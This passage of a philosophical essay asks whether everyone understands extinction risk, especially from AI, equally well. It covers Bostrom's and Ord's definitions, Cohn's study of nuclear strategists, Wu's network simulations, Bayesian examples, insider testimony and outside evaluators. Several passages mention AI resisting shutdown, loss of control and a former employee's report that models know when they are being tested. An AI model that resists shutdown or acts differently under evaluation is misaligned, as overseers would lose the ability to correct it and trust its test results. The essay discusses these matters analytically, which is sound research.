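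A more convincing passage concerns the aftermath of a global catastrophe. A common rule of thumb is that natural disasters injure about three people for every one they kill, and wars are often assumed to injure nine. Wells-Jensen and Beard calculate that a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity might injure anywhere from a third of the survivors to all of them. They acknowledge that the ratios vary a great deal, so the result is little more than a guess. But even the lower figure would leave billions of people injured. Many of them would have to learn to live and work with new impairments, and people who had done so for years could teach them a lot.

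### When there are no survivors

The best objection to this line of argument is that all of these lessons come from people who survived. Someone who studies survivors learns about survivable catastrophes, and may become too confident that humans can adapt to anything. Some Anishinaabe communities found asylum in Canada, but extinction would leave nowhere to go. A Potawatomi philosopher can reasonably call climate change "bad, but not unprecedented," though the same description would be wrong for human extinction.

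Chakrabarty made a more philosophical version of this reply in a 2009 essay. He wrote that people never experience themselves as a species, and that they experience particular effects of climate change but never the whole of it. If so, even a terrible local collapse differs from the end of humanity in more than scale. Its survivors know what happened to them, but may know no more than anyone else about what could happen to everyone. Wylie's maquiladora worker had a similar difficulty, because she knew her factory but not the investors' reasons.

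The reply is right about the final event, but almost nobody can do anything useful by then. Most preventive work concerns earlier stages, when someone has to notice a problem, persuade a company or government to act, and make sure the response does not cause another disaster. People have lived through those stages many times. Some of them know whether managers listened when a poorly paid contractor reported something strange, or whether a government gave up its emergency powers once the emergency was over. Whyte's examples of neglected treaties and harmful rescues are relevant evidence about such institutions. This kind of knowledge could be even more useful in a gradual or passive loss of control, because people would be giving up oversight bit by bit in ordinary workplaces.

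This case is weaker for a sudden catastrophe. If a system went from apparently harmless to lethal within days, no group would suffer early harms and learn from them. People would still have spent years deciding whether to build it, but the best witnesses to those decisions would often be insiders, including well-paid ones.

Also, only some present harms count. An injury from AI is a precursor of a larger catastrophe only if the two share a cause, and in many cases they do not. A woman humiliated by a deepfake has learned how cruelly people can use the technology, but that may be very weak evidence about whether humans could lose control of it. If she reported the video and the company ignored her, she has also learned how that company treats a warning from someone with no power over it. An investigator who wanted to know whether the company would act on a more serious warning should talk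 to her.

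## The case that descriptions of the risk reflect who describes it

The woman with the deepfake would be a useful witness because of what happened to her. Another reply to the universality argument applies before anyone has been hurt. Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a catastrophe, which outcomes belong in the same category, and how to rank it against dangers that kill fewer people. These choices depend partly on what people value, and people in very different circumstances probably wouldn't all make them the same way.

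### How Bostrom and Ord define existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), classifies risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). A car theft is personal and "endurable." A genocide is local and "terminal," because its victims die or permanently lose most of their chance to live as they would wish. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

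In this scheme, Bostrom classes the destruction of Indigenous nations as a local terminal disaster. But he also writes that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues so far have been "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life," because they did not significantly change the total of human happiness and suffering or decide the fate of the species. A reader could accept both claims and still reject the word "ripples" if they consider what each people has lost rather than adding up happiness across the species.

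The second half of the definition, about potential, covers far more than extinction. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four kinds, three of which refer to a "posthuman" stage, when technology has greatly extended people's lives, minds and well-being:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, people or their successors become posthuman, but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
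- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can identify a shriek without first knowing what is desirable. He suggests that many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves, and that if "desirable" includes giving them the chance, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether it does, so the same future could count as a success or a disaster depending on what "desirable" means.

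He later revised the wording in a 2013 paper, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* calls this version the one readers have probably heard most often. It covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and any drastic, lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development." The 2013 paper also replaces the posthuman stage with "technological maturity," roughly the highest level of economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that humanity can then suffer an existential catastrophe just by never reaching that level.

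Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is shorter and mentions no technology: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways this could happen: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value." He does not use "humanity" to mean only members of our species, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that the word does not exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

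### A billion years without advanced technology

Cremer and Kemp show how much the definitions assume with an example in which humans live for another billion years in equal and sustainable societies, but without major technological progress. Under the 2002 definition, this future is a crunch, because nobody ever becomes posthuman. Under the 2013 definition, it is a permanent plateau short of technological maturity, and so again an existential catastrophe. But it is not a universal catastrophe in the strict sense required for the universality argument, because nothing kills these people or takes away their power to govern themselves.

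Ord's definition gives no clear answer until someone says what humanity's potential is. A person who thinks it lies in settling other star systems will say these societies threw it away. Someone who cares most about equality may think the same societies came closer to fulfilling it than we have.

Cremer and Kemp complain that Bostrom's definition treats this future as morally equivalent to a nuclear war that kills everyone. That seems slightly unfair, since two outcomes can share a category without being equally bad. But the category still matters because researchers and donors use it to set priorities. Bostrom suggests that a crunch might be caused by a stable world government run by a religious or ecological movement that stops technological progress. Members of such a movement would presumably call the same event a success.

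### Whose values the definitions carry

Cremer and Kemp trace the definitions to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which together they call the "techno-utopian approach." Transhumanists think forms of life beyond present human biology are worth exploring. Total utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and therefore that adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp were criticizing their own field. When they wrote the paper, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

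They argue that few people share all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires supply much of its funding.

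This evidence is suggestive but thin. A survey of one association's members does not measure the views of people who study existential risk, and neither survey asked the public about the definitions. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They also concede that a view being unrepresentative "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right." They argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, it is risky to let one uncommon view decide which dangers matter, particularly when its supporters already advise governments.

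Cremer and Kemp do not think a vaguer definition solves the problem. Bostrom states his values openly, so a reader can reject them, whereas a word like "potential" may carry values that even the researcher does not notice. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection," a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot know their potential is safe until they have decided what it is. They recognize that this objection has a limit, since almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and people can work to prevent one without agreeing about anything further in the future.

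### Why extinction is easier to agree on

Extinction is the clearest case of that kind. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably want to avoid it, and write that it is "easier to identify universal extinction risks than universal existential risks." People may have different reasons for wanting to avoid it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of future people would never be born. But she and a total utilitarian could still use the same list of ways everyone might die.

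This concession helps the universality argument a good deal. If nearly everyone would recognize the same event as a catastrophe, a description of extinction should depend very little on who gives it. Critics can still say that social position affects how people estimate the probability of extinction, but they have much less reason to say that it affects what "extinction" means.

Some disagreement remains even here. The philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the obvious definitions need revision. For instance, the absence of life on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people were flourishing on other planets. Bostrom notes that his account of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than never existing. A superintelligence that killed everyone might also count as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom still lists that outcome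 as a bang, but Richard Sutton has asked whether humans need to be the final form of intelligent life, which suggests that some AI researchers would describe it differently. Their view is rare, and they are insiders rather than marginalized people.

Loss of control is much harder to describe without choosing between values. If AI systems ran the world and people lived long, comfortable lives, that might not be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, since it could contain a lot of value. But someone who thinks people ought to govern themselves could call it one of the worst possible outcomes, however long and comfortable the lives were.

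In one scenario Bostrom lists among his shrieks, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so the whole future reflects that group's values. He writes that whether this counts as a shriek depends on what those values are. If they were good enough, almost everyone on Earth could permanently lose any say in the future without an existential disaster having occurred. A member of the group and an outsider might well disagree about whether one had occurred, even if they agreed on every prediction about what the machine would do. This weakens the universality argument for loss of control, because its defenders cannot show that everyone loses the same thing until they say what that thing is.

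### Carol Cohn among the nuclear strategists

A profession's everyday vocabulary can exclude things less openly than philosophers' definitions usually do. The best-known example concerns people who planned for a nuclear war that might have killed them along with everyone else. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987) studies American "defense intellectuals," the civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks and produced the theory behind US nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984, Cohn attended a two-week workshop they taught, as one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women. She then spent a year at the host university's center on defense technology and arms control. As a participant observer, she went to lectures, talked with analysts, interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training, and learned to speak as the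 analysts did.

Much of the vocabulary was bland. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and dead civilians were "collateral damage." A "surgically clean" strike was supposed to destroy an opponent's weapons or command centers and little else, but one US government estimate was that such an attack would immediately kill between 2 and 20 million people. Other terms were sexual or religious, and strategists called their community "the nuclear priesthood."

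As an experiment, Cohn asked well-informed questions in plain English. The men responded as if she were ignorant or simpleminded, so she soon switched to the jargon, and they then talked with her at length and in detail. But in the jargon she could no longer say some of what she thought. The analysts' closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability," a balance between numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

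Cohn decided that blunter words would not have been enough, because the theory itself was about weapons. In a scenario she quotes from a 1985 magazine article, each side has only single-warhead missiles. It takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, so an attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys and "ends up worse off than the aggressed." If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, so both sides have an "incentive to strike first." The arithmetic is correct, but in the first case the country that comes out ahead may just have absorbed a thousand nuclear explosions. Cohn concluded that the calculation measured gain and loss in surviving weapons, not in human deaths.

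Cohn thinks the analysts knew that a nuclear war would endanger them too, but that their language let them speak only as users of nuclear weapons, never as victims. If she is right, experts can share a danger with everyone else and still not describe it from the victims' point of view, which is a problem for the universality argument.

Cohn's evidence comes from one observer at one center, with no comparison group. Her own experience is the most persuasive part, because she arrived determined to keep the victims in mind and found that she couldn't. It is less clear that the language changed any decision. Cohn suspected that officials chose weapons for different reasons and used the strategic theory to justify the choices afterwards. Nearly forty years later, Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, still listed as open questions how this language distorts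 policy and whether it makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

People learned the language whatever their sex or politics, and nearly all enjoyed it. Larkin, who first read Cohn's article at a women's college and went on to study nuclear strategy, describes catching herself feeling frustrated when outsiders recoiled from the jargon and fell silent. Outsiders who join the profession seem to lose much of whatever advantage they had in remembering the victims.

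### Bias in one group and insight in another

Defenders of the universality argument can answer that the origin of a belief does not make it false. A definition written by rich young men in Oxford might still be the best one available. This is a sound point, and Cremer and Kemp already grant it in their concession about representativeness. It works best for factual claims, such as whether a system with a goal would resist being switched off, because people can check those against evidence or argument. But a definition of existential catastrophe is partly a choice about what to care about, and when no independent fact can settle that choice, it is reasonable to ask whose values it reflects.

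A harder objection is that if everyone describes the world from some social position, then the critics do too, and nobody's description deserves special trust. This would refute the view that the situated knowledge thesis alone establishes epistemic privilege, but it doesn't show that all positions are equally good. Elsabeth and Janie both know their college from a social position, but only Elsabeth knows which doors she can't open. The objection does mean that a critic needs separate evidence for each advantage she claims.

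That evidence is mostly missing here. To show that a group is biased, a critic has to show that its position led it to overlook or distort something. This doesn't establish that another group has insight, which requires evidence that its members got the same matter right or noticed something the first group missed. A person who thinks constantly of the burned and dying at Hiroshima has remembered what nuclear strategists forgot, but she may be no better than they are at judging whether a new missile makes war more likely.

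After much effort, Cohn saw that two rival arms control proposals shared the assumption that the superpowers' conflict would never end, and then realized that she had known this before she joined the center. That is a small piece of evidence for an outsider's insight. But she also gained new questions that she says she could not have had without being inside, such as which institutions were responsible for building more weapons.

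### The argument over pluralism

Without proof that any one group sees the risks better, it is natural to conclude that the field should listen to several. Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023) drew this conclusion in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, after a workshop the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held in May of that year. The eighteen signatories define existential risk differently. Some use Bostrom's or Ord's idea of lost potential, while others follow Mitchell and Chaudhury in refusing to separate the end of humanity from the end of particular communities and their worlds.

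They argue mainly from uncertainty. Evidence on existential risk is so sparse, they say, that several sets of assumptions may be equally reasonable, and researchers should pursue more than one in case some are wrong. They add that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have reached alone, that broad coalitions help in politics, and that no one can be certain which ethical theory is right. They ask for more methods and disciplines, and for more diversity of nationality, class, gender, race and ability, though they accept that this would bring more conflict and make quick agreement on priorities harder. These arguments don't require the claim that disadvantaged people understand extinction better than others.

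The statement got a mixed reception on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good and are prominent in the field. One commenter objected that it praised pluralism without naming anything researchers had wrongly neglected. The researcher John Halstead wrote that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the forum was really an attempt to fold effective altruism into other left-wing movements. If differences were a strength in themselves, he argued, the signatories should want many more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who favor a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and plainly they did not. He also thought effective altruism was a tiny and unusual part of the world's efforts to do good, so making it resemble the rest would reduce the overall variety of ideas.

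Gideon Futerman, the statement's principal author, replied that it concerned a whole academic field and that its signatories held very different views. He agreed that any community has to exclude some people and that where to draw the line is a politically charged question, and he said he did not want racists or homophobes in this one. But he thought it was a mistake to abandon pluralism because its limits are hard to set. When another commenter asked how to attract conservatives, he suggested developing an account of existential risk from the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative.

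Halstead was right that Futerman and colleagues gave no rule for deciding which differences help. His suspicion about their politics is a weaker objection, because a call for pluralism can be correct even if most of the people making it are on the left. If the field leans left, as the commenter who asked about conservatives believed, the group's argument from uncertainty is also a reason to recruit from the right. Futerman accepted this more readily in the comments than the group did in its statement.

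Futerman also doubted that anyone could be an expert on existential risk, given that the events have not occurred. This undercuts the authority of Bostrom and Ord and any excluded group's claim to expertise equally. His more useful replies named research that the field had neglected, such as studies that start from what makes societies vulnerable, or maps of how one failure causes others. Researchers could try these to see whether they turn up anything new. Testing whether new kinds of people would turn up anything new is harder, though Cohn's year suggests a simple method. A research group could invite outsiders in and write down what they ask during the first few weeks, because by her account strange things stopped seeming strange after about that long.

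## Whether equal danger implies equal knowledge

An outsider who joins a research group learns more about the catastrophe it studies, but her stake stays the same, because the catastrophe would still kill her along with everyone else. So the universality argument's conclusion, that nobody understands a danger better than anyone else, doesn't follow from its premise that the danger threatens everyone equally.

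Suppose a seismologist and her neighbor would die in the same earthquake. She knows how often the local fault has slipped and what a series of small tremors might mean. He knows that the builder who renovated both their houses took out a supporting wall. Neither learned this by having more to lose than the other. If the seismologist then puts her house up for sale, she still has the better evidence about the fault, but she also has a reason to tell herself that the tremors are nothing.

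People's stakes, their evidence and their motives for heeding it can all vary separately. The universality argument's list of ways a social position can give better insight omits the simplest, which is being where a warning sign appears. Having more to lose may make someone look harder for such signs, or make her too frightened to look, but it doesn't by itself give her any evidence.

Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) makes a similar division for knowledge of oppression. Oppressed people tend to have more informative experiences, better incentives and a more reliable network of other people to ask. Social location is only a proxy for these. If an investigator knows nothing about two people except that one belongs to an oppressed group, she should ask that one about oppression. But if both belong to the same racial minority, and she learns that only one of them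 has suffered discrimination, she should mostly use that fact instead of group membership to decide whom to ask. For extinction, social location is probably a much weaker proxy, so it makes more sense to ask what a particular person has seen.

### How far a warning should move people

Suppose two groups both think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The first group is in a position to notice a fairly clear warning, which appears with probability 0.6 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if it is not. The second can notice only a vaguer sign, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Bayes' theorem gives the probability each group should reach after seeing its sign:

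- First group: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%
- Second group: (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.21 ≈ 14%

The clear warning is six times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, while the vague sign is only one and a half times as likely. The difference between the two groups' estimates comes entirely from these ratios. The calculation doesn't include what anyone would lose, so the result is the same whether the catastrophe kills both groups or neither. The stakes do matter to what people should do about a 14% chance.

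The same numbers also show what each group should think if its sign fails to appear:

| | Before | After seeing its sign | After seeing no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (clear warning) | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Second group (vague sign) | 10% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

Better evidence can therefore reassure people as well as alarm them. If no warning appears, the well-placed group should be calmer than the other, and the two could disagree without either having made a mistake.

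If the catastrophe has no precursors, or only ones that are equally likely whether or not it is coming, both groups stay at 10%. The universality argument fits this case best, but it depends on both equal stakes and the absence of informative signs, and its defenders usually argue only for equal stakes.

The example also doesn't identify the groups. The first might be poorly paid contractors who see a system misbehave, or executives who read the internal reports. Probability theory shows that a better-placed group can exist, but identifying its members takes an investigation.

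### A simulation in which being ignored helps

The first group could tell the second what it saw. If the second group believed the report, its estimate would also rise to 40%, or to 50% if it had also seen its own sign and the two signs were independent. But standpoint theorists have long argued that powerful people often disregard what people below them say. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used computer simulations to ask whether a group could end up better informed just because others ignored it.

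Each simulation contains a small community of agents, simple programs that stand for people. They all face the same problem, similar to that of doctors choosing between two drugs. Every agent knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, it tries the drug it favors, records how often the drug works, and updates its belief using Bayes' theorem.

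Agents also learn from one another. Members of the marginalized group update on everyone's results, while members of the dominant group update only on results from their own group. Wu gives the example of Blanche, who keeps listening to a family that does not fully believe what she says.

Trials of the old drug are uninformative, because everyone already knows how well it works. So if bad luck in the early trials convinces every agent that the new drug is worse, they all go back to the old one and never discover their mistake.

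Wu ran each version of the simulation 10,000 times. The marginalized group reached the right answer more often than the dominant group and got there faster, partly because its members had more data. But they also reached the right answer more often than agents in a community where everyone learned from everyone, even though those agents had access to all the results too. This is because the dominant group, which sees fewer results, takes longer to settle on an answer. After an unlucky start, some of its members keep testing the new drug, and the marginalized agents can see those tests and correct themselves. The community as a whole did worse than one in which everyone listened, and Wu warns against treating the result as a reason to ignore anyone.

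Every agent in this model has the same stake, since they all face the same two drugs and get the same payoff when one works. Both groups also draw their starting beliefs from the same range. They still end up knowing different amounts because of who listens to whom, so the model is a counterexample to the general claim that equal stakes produce equal knowledge.

Wu also tried versions in which agents mostly had contacts in their own group, so members of a small marginalized group could hear from fewer agents than dominant agents did. The marginalized agents still reached the truth more often, but no longer sooner. When dominant agents discounted the marginalized group's results instead of ignoring them, the two groups always ended up agreeing, and the marginalized group reached the shared view first.

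In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose earlier models Wu built on, discusses how hard it is to tell when a network model fits a real social system. Wu's model fits extinction badly because its agents learn from repeated trials and lose only a payoff when a trial fails. Nobody can build a superintelligence many times and count how often it causes extinction. The model might fit some precursors, such as repeated tests of two methods for keeping an AI system under control, but only if the marginalized group can see the dominant group's results, as the model assumes.

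Wu points out that the dominant group gains an advantage if it keeps its own results secret while still learning from the other group's. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) develops this case for scientists in industry, who can read academic papers while withholding their own findings. In a more general version of the drug problem, where agents start out uncertain about both drugs, the group that withheld its results was right more often than the group that shared and, in most settings, more often than a community where everybody shared. Each group learns best when it alone withholds and worst when only the other does, so both have a reason to keep secrets.

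AI companies fit this description fairly well. Their researchers can read whatever outsiders publish, while outsiders see only what the companies choose to release. Wu's work therefore gives more reason to think that company staff have an advantage in knowing what the newest systems can do than to think that a content moderator in Nairobi has one.

### Whether oppression itself gives the advantage

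The advantage of Wu's marginalized agents comes entirely from the data, and they learn nothing from the experience of being ignored. The philosopher Lidal Dror reached a related conclusion about real people in his 2023 article *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* Vanello (2025) summarizes and partly disputes Dror's article in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*.

Dror argues that oppression is wrong largely because of how people treat others, for instance by restricting their freedom. Claims about this concern social structures, and one person's feelings do not make them true or false. So someone who has never been oppressed can in principle learn to justify such claims, notice subtler cases and recognize oppression in a new setting. Oppressed people tend to know more about oppression because they usually have more relevant experience and more motivation to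 understand it, but other people can gain the same knowledge. Dror concludes that privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance, since they could have found out.

Vanello agrees about the blame but thinks Dror leaves something out. A historian may know more than a Holocaust survivor about the causes of the Holocaust, but we would not simply replace the survivor's testimony with the historian's. The survivor understands what it means to live as someone to whom this happened, and the pain of living that way is part of what made the Holocaust evil. Vanello does not claim that this understanding puts survivors in a better position to know about the wrong overall.

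Walter and Mossner (2026) argue in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* that some knowledge of oppression is irreducibly emotional, and that people in dominant positions cannot obtain it even in principle. One of their examples is a woman who feels uneasy about a sexist compliment although she believes she ought to be flattered. She learns from her unease that something is wrong before she can put it into words.

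These replies have some force for oppression but help little with extinction, because both depend on a person having lived through the wrong in question, and nobody has lived through extinction. Emotions could still help people notice its precursors. A junior employee who feels uneasy when her manager laughs off an incident may have noticed something real about the company, though someone would have to check.

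Dror's argument applies more easily to extinction. Whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off does not depend on how anybody feels, so a person can judge the question without having been oppressed, and oppression alone won't give her the answer. On his view, an oppressed person would have an advantage here only if her life had happened to give her relevant evidence or a stronger motive to heed it. That is possible, and may even be common for evidence about how institutions treat warnings, but her position does not guarantee it.

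His point about blame applies less clearly here, because it assumes that ignorant people could have learned the truth if they had tried. Tilton and Toole distinguish two reasons for accepting someone else's judgment. Most of us defer to climate scientists because we lack the time to learn what they know, although we could in principle. In "pure" deference, the person who defers is in some way unable to learn the truth. Knowledge of unreleased AI systems falls between the two. Anyone could understand the test results with enough study, but members of the public do not have access to them.

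### The people inside the companies

The staff of AI companies are the clearest case of people who share a danger with everyone else but have more evidence about it. How much more they know is uncertain. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* estimates that an insider's advantage is roughly like having information about AI from two and a half months in the future. The author asked some company staff, whose median view was similar, but wanted someone to do a proper survey. If the estimate is about right, the advantage is small for forecasting the next twenty years, but it could be decisive if a dangerous system took only weeks to go from its first internal tests to serious damage.

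The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between the rest of the world and "people who think they're on the inside." Someone can think they're on the inside because they belong to the AI safety community, without ever having seen an unreleased model. Leicht was wary of talking to a mass audience about existential risk without knowing that people had enough background to contribute, and he admitted he had no solution. Much of that gap consists of things anyone could read and learn, so better explanations would help. Leicht pointed to a different gap when he discussed AI's effects on jobs with ChinaTalk. He said that AI companies hold much of the most important data, including very good statistics on how people use their systems. That gap would close only if the companies disclosed the data.

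Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows what an insider can and cannot add. He announced it on X on September 8, 2026. According to Huamani (2026), he said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

He gave more detail in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), some of it from direct observation. He said that models know when people are testing them, which is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead. Only an insider would notice these things. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because companies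 under pressure to race "have to cut corners." This inference about competition may well be true, but an economist who had never entered an AI company could make it just as well.

So his testimony is good evidence about the mood in the companies and about how models behave in tests, but weaker evidence about extinction. Others share his concern. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of top AI companies had called on the US government that summer to pace the technology's development.

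Franzen (2026), a journalist who disagreed with Coxon, was unusually open about how little access he had. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he lists the embargoed information, briefings, events and product demonstrations that reporters get, and says he has taken no money from companies that make generative AI. He mainly argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. He may be wrong, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, but anyone can examine whether greater intelligence makes a system care about people without seeing secret test results. Access to the companies matters most when the dispute is about what their systems do.

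### Money and self-selection

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right, and four months is not long to learn how a company behaves.

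It is hard to tell which way a financial interest pushes. An employee with shares might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a machine that could end the world also sounds valuable. These two suspicions have different consequences. In the earlier example, suppose insiders who see the clear warning speak up only half the time, whether the warning is right or wrong. Hearing a warning should still raise a listener's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 40%, because a warning is still six times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. But silence should now reassure her less, lowering her estimate to about 7.6% instead of 4.7%.

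Suppose instead that insiders who see a warning sign always report it, but those who have seen nothing still raise the alarm half the time because it helps their share price. An alarm should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 14%, no higher than the vague sign would. The listener has to judge which of these cases is closer to the truth, and someone who gave up shares to speak is at least less likely to be raising the alarm for profit without having seen anything.

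There is good reason to think some insiders keep quiet. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch discusses what stops people at AI companies from raising safety concerns. His organization anonymously connects potential whistleblowers with independent experts. It is also campaigning for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, because it believes retaliation is widespread. A lack of public warnings from a company is therefore weak evidence that its staff have seen nothing worrying.

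Self-selection affects what insiders believed before they had any inside information. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and the founders of some of the best-known companies worried about its dangers from the start. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, suggested in a survey quoted by Transformer that something would seem to have gone wrong if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. But people who become frightened enough may leave, as Coxon did, so the staff who remain could be calmer than the evidence warrants.

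In the example, an employee who already put the chance of catastrophe at 30% would reach 72% after seeing the same clear warning that takes others from 10% to 40%. Her estimate is higher only because she started higher, so an outsider who hears just the 72% could overestimate the strength of her evidence. Outsiders should therefore ask insiders what they have seen that changed their minds, and pay less attention to their final estimates.

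### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can see some of the evidence without receiving a salary or shares from the company. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. METR went further in early 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text those models write while reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

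That statement is useful because a reader who finds no warning in a report needs to know whether the evaluators found none or the company removed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes a similar approach to one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR read five passages that were left out of the public version, read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It then tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

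Evaluators get this kind of access only when a company agrees to it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluations and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was a partnership, while the 2025 evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. Without a company's help, evaluators presumably cannot see its unreleased models or internal reviews.

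METR's evaluators have a much weaker financial interest than employees do. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and tokens (the units of model usage). Self-selection remains a problem, because people who devote their careers to testing AI for catastrophic risks presumably thought those risks were serious before they started. Evaluators also have some reason to be gentle if they want to be invited back, because the companies decide whom to let in.

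Evaluators' reports probably deserve more trust than a company's assurances and, on technical questions, more than a single former employee's impressions. Evaluators have seen some of what employees see and have less to gain from the answer. But evaluators who only test models and read documents will miss some of what Coxon noticed as an employee, such as how colleagues talked about rival companies. They could ask junior staff and contractors about that, if the company allows it.

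## Whether catastrophic harm would fall evenly

The universality argument assumes that a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, even though people such as an AI company's chief executive and one of its contractors may know very different things about the system that causes it. This assumption matters because if a catastrophe reached some people first or spared some, those still alive could learn from it and warn others.

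### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study disasters distinguish the event itself from the conditions that make it deadly. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied this approach to existential risk with a short formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human societies, and exposure is where the two meet. In their example, a major earthquake is a risk only if there are buildings or institutions it could bring down and they stand in an earthquake zone.

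Liu and colleagues thought the field paid too much attention to hazards that could wipe out humanity on their own and neglected slower, "boring" collapses, in which a modest shock hits a fragile society. Some of the weaknesses they list come from omission, such as the lack of a defense against asteroids. Others come from negligence, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops. A few are intentional. For example, nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher risk of accidental war because they think it strengthens deterrence. According to *What could go wrong?*, the United Nations disaster office used the same three terms in a 2023 report to describe hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes.

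The formula treats humanity as a single system and does not compare groups within it, but it can easily be extended to do so. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. On the hill, the water would reach one home in ten and kill 1% of the people it reached. By the river, it would reach nine homes in ten and kill 5%. Each resident's annual risk of death is then:

- On the hill: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000
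- By the river: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 45 in 100,000

The people by the river are 45 times as likely to die in the same flood. If the event instead killed everyone in town wherever they were, exposure and vulnerability would both equal 1 for every resident, and everyone's annual risk would be 1%. A premise of the universality argument is that extinction works this way.

Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards would harm everyone equally. If a physics experiment accidentally made this part of space uninhabitable, no one's house or savings would protect them. The question for AI is which scenarios would be like that and which would harm some people more than others, as the flood does.

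People exposed to danger are also not always disadvantaged or oppressed. Liu and colleagues point out that many people stay in San Francisco, Tehran and other dangerous places for reasons of culture, identity or money. Some of them could afford to leave, while others, like the Indigenous island communities Whyte describes, have little choice.

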